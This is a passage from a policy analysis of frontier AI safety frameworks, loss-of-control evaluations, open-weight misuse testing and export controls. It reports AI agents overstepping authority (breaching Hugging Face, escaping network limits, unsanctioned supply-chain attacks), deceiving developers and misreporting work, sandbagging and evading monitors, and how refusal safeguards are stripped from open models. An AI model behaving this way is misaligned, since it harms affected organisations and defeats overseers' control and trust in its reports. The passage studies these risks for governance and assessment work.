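OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code and also serves as its framework under California's SB 53. It has three tiers for loss of control:

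- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations where testers have prompted it heavily.
- **Tier 2:** the model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts).
- **Tier 3:** the model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

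Each tier combines skill with stealth, and OpenAI gives no rule for a model that has one without the other. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would be hard to assign to a tier. They attacked skilfully, but some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably not authorised, which a stealthy model would not do.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough, but the published text does not list specific safeguards for any loss-of-control tier. The Code requires a signatory's full framework to describe the safeguards for each tier, so the AI Office may have seen safeguards that are not public.

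The older document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach. Its second version has three "Tracked Categories", which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Autonomous replication, bypassing safety mechanisms and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) are only "Research Categories", for areas that OpenAI did not yet understand or could not yet test well. Most of what the Code means by loss of control therefore has no threshold that requires safeguards.

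*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the safeguards sections do not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair from an auditor's point of view, because an auditor can check that a safeguard exists but has no stated standard for judging whether it is good enough.

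OpenAI announced another rewrite on 18 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explained that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a framework that would cover training as well as deployment, and reported that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. No new edition appears to have followed by the end of November. OpenAI described parts of its new practice in separate posts instead:

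- In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star".
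- In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Until a new edition appears, anyone assessing OpenAI should cite version 2 for the company's thresholds and treat the posts as evidence of what it did on the dates they give.

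Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind instead assesses whether a model has enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, to undermine human control. Its first response is automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, though it acknowledges that more advanced models may need better methods that researchers have yet to develop. The company also requires a safety case for models that could greatly speed up AI research, including when it uses them internally on a large scale. Its own reviewers decide whether the safety case is convincing.

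Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, relies on periodic risk reports in which the company argues how much risk its models pose. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the February 2026 report looked for the joint presence of means, motive and opportunity. A written argument can deal with propensity more easily than a capability tier can. It gives outsiders more detail but is harder for them to check, because there is no fixed threshold at which the company should have reached a different conclusion.

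xAI chose a number. Under its August 2025 framework, a model was fit for deployment if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise state as true. This is a real propensity threshold, which is rare, and anyone with access to the model can check it. But a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass, and lying under pressure is only a small part of loss of control.

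In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sets two kinds of threshold, yellow lines and red lines. A model that crosses a yellow line, which is an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A model that crosses a red line should not be deployed, and its developer should suspend work on it. The framework considers where people use a model as well as what it can do, so assessors still have to judge which environments are realistic.

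### What separated 13 models in one study

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to turn these ideas into a single score. They reasoned from criminology, where some theories explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. Their score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

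The evaluation used 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of behaviour, grouped into motive, capability and evasion. Motive covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Capability covers autonomy, cyberattacks, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Evasion covers situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage of monitors. The score for each group is the average of the scores for its aspects.

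A model with a motive of 0.4, a capability of 0.6 and an evasion of 0.4 would score 0.096. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are small partly because each is the product of three fractions. Even a model with 0.55 on all three factors would score only 0.17.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by building 20 scenarios with 20 test cases each in sealed computer environments. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could kill another agent's process and describe this as routine maintenance. In another, it could persuade a more privileged agent to hand over an access token. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the dangerous action and a monitor running on the older model GPT-4.1 missed it.

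Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 13 models. When the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of averages, the correlation fell to 0.57. A developer could therefore use the score to decide which model to examine more closely, but it is much less useful for predicting which situation will go wrong. The higher figure is also uncertain. Even if the 13 models were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

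General capability did not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure, mainly because the two models differed in evasion. The models differed little in their knowledge of dangerous weapons, with scores from 0.58 to 0.74, but much more in autonomy and cyber skills.

The researchers tested three Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made the models' motives worse, raising the motive score by 18 to 33 per cent, and generally improved their capability. This is one of the more useful results for a regulator because comparing the same models under two settings rules out most other explanations.

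The study's main weakness is that in at least one scenario, the agent's instructions were to secretly store a piece of attack code before deleting the original. An agent that does so is obeying, so part of the failure rate measures willingness to follow bad instructions rather than loss of control.

The averaging is also a problem, because an agent needs only one way to escape a monitor. If it is excellent at sabotage and poor at persuasion, the average makes it look mediocre. A model also scores higher for knowing it is being watched, even if it never acts on that knowledge, as was largely the case with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers list interactions between the factors and more realistic simulations as unfinished work.

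The separate measurements can guide retraining. Retraining Qwen3.5-27B only on the motives where it had scored badly cut its failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent, with little loss of general ability. Retraining on all five motives cut failures by the same amount but reduced general ability more. Also telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from this model lowered the rate to 22 per cent, which still left more than a fifth of cases ending in an undetected failure.

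### The UK institute's runs

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested newer models, focusing on what agents do without permission. In July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The share of runs with such actions, about 8 per cent, is a better measure of how often agents act without permission than the number of actions, because an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action may well take another. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5 to 14 per cent.

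Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, the institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. In some tests it carried on after being told that anything not listed was out of scope, and in some it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

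The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the figures are for the model alone, not the product customers received. Leaving the safeguards out is the right choice for measuring the model's propensity to attack, since a safeguard that blocks an attack would hide the attempt. The institute also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it realised it was in a simulation.

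The institute's main published test of self-replication is RepliBench, from April 2025. It divides the problem into 20 groups of tasks, such as renting a server, copying a model's weights and passing an identity check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when the institute used only the hardest versions of the tasks. It had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies of itself running. The institute concluded that no model it tested was a credible threat at the time.

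Agents have improved so much since then that this conclusion is now too old to rely on. The method is also limited, because success on separate parts does not show that a model can complete the whole chain. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five steps would complete all five only about a third of the time, though it would do better if it could try again after a failure.

### Why a clean result may mislead

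A test can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than it can prove that the model lacks one. Breaking out of a sandbox once shows that an agent can do it, but if the agent fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. In its governance framework, OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

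Propensity is harder to prove or rule out, because it depends on the situation. A model that behaves well when its task is easy may behave badly when the task is impossible, as many of the tasks were before the July breach. Testers can sample only a few of the situations an agent will meet, and a small sample can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in one of every 1,000 runs on average. The chance of seeing no instance of this is about 89 per cent in 122 runs, and still about 67 per cent in 400. If customers run the agent a million times, it will exceed its authority about 1,000 times.

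A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent runs show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 400 runs, that is 0.75 per cent. Twenty cases that differ only in surface details, like those in each of the Tsinghua team's scenarios, provide less information than 20 independent ones.

More runs do not help if the model behaves differently whenever it notices a test. The Tsinghua team measured how well the models could tell which stage of development they were in and whether a monitor was present, and the average score was 0.71. Sandbagging averaged 0.18 and sabotage 0.21, so most models that recognised monitoring showed little of either behaviour.

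In the sandbagging tests, researchers asked a model the same questions about dangerous knowledge under two prompts, one describing a monitored evaluation and the other describing unmonitored use, and compared its accuracy. In another version, they told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above a certain level. A gap between the two conditions is good evidence of sandbagging, but the lack of a gap is weaker evidence against it, because a model that recognized both prompts as tests would answer the same way under each.

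A model can also look worse than it is if it knows it is being tested. An agent may attack victims it believes are simulated because it thinks no harm will follow, and in the UK institute's tests that belief would have been correct. The institute responded that the agent had still broken its instructions. This is persuasive for an agent whose value depends on staying within its limits, but it does not show how often the same model would attack a real company.

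The Code partly addresses these problems. It classes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms as deceptive, and it calls for evaluators to document how their test environment differs from the real world. If a developer trains a model on examples of bad behaviour as a safeguard, the model may stop showing that behaviour in tests but still have the tendency. The Model Report has to disclose this kind of limitation.

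OpenAI responds to this problem by depending less on any single test. During training it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its own research environment, and it tests what it calls monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes this in its reasoning.

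On 30 November 2026 OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common yardsticks. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it tracks general ability. It could help determine when stricter monitoring becomes necessary, but it would not show whether the monitoring works.

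Stix and colleagues instead advise decision-makers to start with where a system is used, which tools it has and what it may do with them, because people can decide these directly, while nobody understands well enough how capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control. For each tool, decision-makers should ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible, then grant only the permissions the task requires. A deployer can follow this advice without knowing anything about the model's propensities. However, agents may gain access that nobody gave them, which is how those at OpenAI reached the internet. Limits on permissions work only if the barriers enforcing them hold, so testers have to attack those barriers too.

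### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, after internal tests, OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex that October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It carried on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and did not always report its actions accurately. OpenAI also found it more deceptive than its predecessor.

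These findings are about propensity, and nothing in the reports suggests that the company held the model back because it had become too capable. The model had improved in a way that customers would have liked. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes progress against "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a difficult task. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its limits. OpenAI had also trained the research model mainly responsible for the July breach to be persistent. These two cases are a good reason to test for overreach whenever a developer advertises an agent as more persistent, although two cases from one company do not prove a general rule.

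Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear that the agent in another OpenAI incident that month ran on a different model. On 20 September, that agent, which was still in training, got round the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, after which OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests before release and is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company.

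The case shows that a developer can act on propensity findings even when that means holding back a product. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. The case is less useful as a precedent because OpenAI has not published the standard that the model missed. Neither of its frameworks limits how often a model may exceed its scope or misreport its work. The company gave no failure rates, and the press accounts mention no outside test of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released the model's predecessor despite the UK institute's results from testing it without safeguards, so the acceptable level must lie somewhere between the two models. Because stopping a release is at the company's discretion, it could decide to allow the next one under more commercial pressure.

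OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This plan broadly follows the Code's sequence of withholding a model, adding safeguards and assessing it again. Retraining also risks teaching the model what the scope tests look like, so the new assessment should include tests not used in the retraining, preferably run by someone outside the company.

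A reviewer should also ask whether OpenAI's staff kept using the shelved model. Cancelling a release protects customers, but an agent can also exceed its authority on the developer's own network. The Code's rule on unacceptable risk covers internal use, whereas OpenAI's governance framework applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases".

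## Testing a model for misuse before its weights are published

A developer that hosts its own model can test the version customers will use and fix it later if the tests missed something. Once the weights are published, users can modify the model, and the developer can't fix the copies they have downloaded. Before publication, the assessor therefore has to judge what a capable adversary could turn the model into, and how much that would add to what the adversary can already get.

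### What a refusal proves

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger of misuse by reporting how often the model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these refusal rates describe only the released version, not one that someone has retrained to comply.

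People can remove the guardrails of open models from Meta and Google within minutes, according to Financial Times tests republished in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Three months later, researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (2026).

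Refusal training still stops casual users who would not go looking for an altered copy. It gives little protection against anyone who does look.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions this test was meant to answer. The first was whether an adversary could raise the larger version to the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

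The study went through five steps:

1. **Describe the adversary.** Wallace and colleagues assumed someone with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch.
2. **Remove the refusals.** They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
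3. **Raise the dangerous capabilities.** They trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.
4. **Test the original and altered versions.** The final tests included professional-level puzzles that the researchers had kept out of the training.
5. **Compare the results** with those of other open models, OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, human experts.

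In biology, the alterations greatly raised the model's scores on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent. Testing only the released version would have missed this. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On one of OpenAI's tests it scored one point higher than a version of o3 that did not refuse, and on the others it scored lower.

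SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and in the simulated networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused a cyber task, so there were no refusals to remove. It usually failed because it was a poor agent. For example, it wasted time on slow commands or gave up on a good approach too soon.

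Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, partly because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. OpenAI released the model.

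Wallace and colleagues did not alter the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss, so their comparison overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models. This bias supports their finding that the release added little, but the comparison does not establish the absolute level of danger. The researchers aimed to test the "worst case", but they used limited training data and simple tools. An assessor should read the scores as a lower bound, since a better-equipped adversary might have got more out of the model.

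The cyber result has also become a poor guide to newer models. If a model is safe mainly because it is bad at agentic tasks, the next release may lose that protection even if its hacking knowledge is unchanged. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

### How the institutes tested models in 2026

Outsiders had an unusual chance to test Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Other developers could copy this sequence, because they can still withdraw a model that is available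 only as a hosted service. However, the four days between the assessment and the planned deadline for the weights left very little time to act on a bad result.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

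In the other test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. But an attacker needs only one success, and if the true rate is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 65 per cent.

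UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the finding does not extend to a well-defended company.

This was not worst-case testing in OpenAI's sense. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and they do not describe any retraining. The lack of retraining matters less for cyber tasks than it would for biology, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Specialised training or better tools might still have raised its scores.

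It is unclear how many developers tested altered versions of their own 2026 models. The Irish Times quotes an unnamed person close to Meta as saying that the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any model that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce the risk enough. An assessor would need to know whether Meta measures those capabilities before or after trying to remove the safeguards.

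### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI paired each open model with a closed model of similar ability and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models. The headline range therefore somewhat understates V4-Pro's lag, although AISI considers its network tests weaker evidence than the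 short tasks because it has fewer of them.

AISI warns that these results cover only cyber capabilities and allow no conclusions about others, such as biology. It also says it does not know whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Adding 4 to 7 months to April would put equivalent open models between August and November, but that calculation assumes open models will repeat those jumps.

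Estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the general gap at four to eight months. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI found in May 2026 that V4-Pro was about eight months behind. The gap on AISI's short tasks was five months. A longer gap makes a release look less harmful, so developers and critics can choose different figures to support their case. A risk assessment should therefore name the test behind any figure it uses.

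Price may also matter, because a weaker model that costs much less can make many more attempts for the same money. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model, regardless of what else is available. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because little can be done about an open model after it is published.

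The size of the marginal risk depends on what the assessor compares the model with. The network test of Kimi K3 gives three different answers:

| What the adversary already has | Average steps completed, of 32 | What Kimi K3 adds with its 17 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, an open model | 11 | 6 steps |
| The leading closed US models, safeguards off | 28.5 | Nothing; it is 11.5 steps behind |
| The same closed models, safeguards on | Not measured | Unknown |

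Kimi K3 is a clear advance on GLM-5.2, and by that comparison publishing it raises the risk, but it adds nothing to what the leading closed models can do. The institutes, though, tested those closed models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. A criminal who cannot get past the safeguards therefore cannot use a closed model to reach 28.5 steps.

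The baseline should therefore be the best tool the adversary in the scenario could realistically use. For a state with its own advanced models, Kimi K3's weights may add nothing. For a small criminal group, GLM-5.2 is probably the better baseline. OpenAI's study compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what someone could get from o3 by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. This assumes a highly skilled adversary. If most criminals would have got much less out of o3, the release of gpt-oss gave them more than the comparison suggests.

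A second problem is that acceptable increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose models become seriously dangerous at a score of 60, the best open model scores 40, and every developer considers an increase of 4 points acceptable. Five releases later, the best open model scores 60, although each developer found the marginal risk acceptable. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so a developer that waits for a rival to publish first can show a marginal risk of zero. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. A developer should therefore set an absolute limit in advance and use marginal risk only for models below it.

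### Removing dangerous material from the training data

An adversary who removes a model's refusals cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. Filtering the training data is therefore attractive for open-weight models, but the results depend on how thoroughly it is done.

OpenAI filtered harmful content out of gpt-oss's training data, especially on hazardous biology, and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology. Halving the data had no substantial effect, probably because facts that appear in many documents remain after half of those documents are removed.

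For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it. But the models could use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

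Those 300 million tokens are less impressive as a measure of resistance than they sound. With the European Commission's formula for training computation, they come to:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Under the Commission's hardware assumptions, that is about seven hours on a single H100 chip. The adversary in OpenAI's study could use many thousands of times as much computing time, though it would also need to find good data. Filtering at this level makes misuse harder for a hobbyist or a small group, but it may not stop a well-funded team.

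China's Framework 2.0 advises developers to exclude this kind of sensitive data from training. That is closer to the *Deep Ignorance* experiment than to OpenAI's halving, and the evidence favours exclusion. The advice is less useful for an agent with a browser, which can look up what its developer left out. It is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, where finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing it. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model with a search tool, and should not count the filter as a safeguard in its cyber assessment.

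### The dispute over restricting release

In July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, the industry began to argue publicly about whether governments should restrict such models at all. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that more than 70 companies had signed it, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

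OpenAI and Google signed after publication, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a company can think open models are risky and still oppose banning them.

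The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to investigate its own breach after the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the forensic work as an attack, according to CBS News. The signatories also point out that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that open models let many more people find flaws and develop safeguards.

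Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning US businesses from using them would not stop misuse, because the people who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also supported stricter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation of US models by Chinese companies. The signatories also want legal remedies for unlawful distillation, but defend the technique itself as a normal part of development.

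The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and gives biology as an example. An attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The Hugging Face case is not evidence against this, because a company can often patch software within days of finding a flaw. Both sides may be right about the field they have in mind, which is a reason to test and decide separately for each kind of harm.

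The signatories' case is weaker when they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". An open model cannot be withheld once it has caused harm, so the decision to release it has to rely on tests done beforehand. The signatories also argue that outsiders will find flaws, but finding a flaw does not fix the copies people already have.

Mandatory testing has unsolved problems. Someone has to choose the baseline and the acceptable level of risk, and two competent assessors could disagree on both. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it has an interest in preventing them.

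Commercial interests are involved throughout the debate, though they don't determine whether an argument is sound. Critics of the closed-model companies, including the Trump administration's adviser David Sacks, suspect these companies of wanting rules that would burden their competitors. Many of the letter's signatories sell the chips and cloud services that customers need to run open models themselves.

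Some proposals fall between these two positions. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers, like everyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. An article in Just Security proposes deciding how to release each model based on its risks. Either approach would require the kind of testing OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

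### Export controls

Export controls are poorly suited to published weights, and US rules long reflected this. A rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, removed the control on weights and tightened the controls on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power.

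The argument for export controls therefore applies mostly to chips. Amodei argues that China cannot make enough chips itself, so restricting exports to it slows the training of powerful models beyond the reach of US law, including models whose developers would publish the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that the controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints.

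The article in Just Security argues against controlling the models themselves. Such controls would probably be porous, because they try to keep certain people away from public information, and they could harm innovation and American influence. They also do nothing about criminals in the exporting country. According to a later Just Security article, controls can buy time but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI when open models and the people who adapt them are spread around the world.

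On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including users the order did not cover. An article in Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the next day. Z.ai must have prepared the release well before the order, so the order did not cause it. But foreign customers who had lost access to a closed model could now download an open one that was only a few months behind in cyber capability.

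China may soon restrict such downloads itself. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. The technical thresholds include 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would be exempt, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Developers keep control of models hosted this way. The American rule of 2025 had instead exempted published weights.

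Preventing misuse is probably not the main motive for China's draft export rules. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the existing export catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. Since 16 October, companies have had to register covered exports, including licences of Chinese technology to foreigners. The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. It is still uncertain whether putting weights on a public website counts as an export. If the final rules treat it as one, Chinese developers whose models meet the thresholds will need official permission to publish the weights, even if worst-case tests find little risk of misuse.

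## Monitoring models in use

Tests before release cannot cover every situation, so the EU and Chinese texts also call for companies to monitor models after release. How much a company can monitor depends mostly on whose computers run the model. A company can record everything done by an agent it hosts, but if it publishes a model's weights, it learns nothing from the copies other people run.

### Who has to monitor what

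Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must keep gathering information about its systemic-risk model's capabilities, propensities and effects after release. A signatory that builds the model into its own products must monitor it there too. The text published by the Future of Life Institute lists eleven example methods, including anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, searches of software repositories and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories must take the examples into account but need not use any particular one.

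The signatory must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may skip this if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

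The signatory uses what it learns in its Model Report, which it must update if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a change in how customers use the model or a near miss. It must also send the AI Office an update for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when a more capable model is due within a month.

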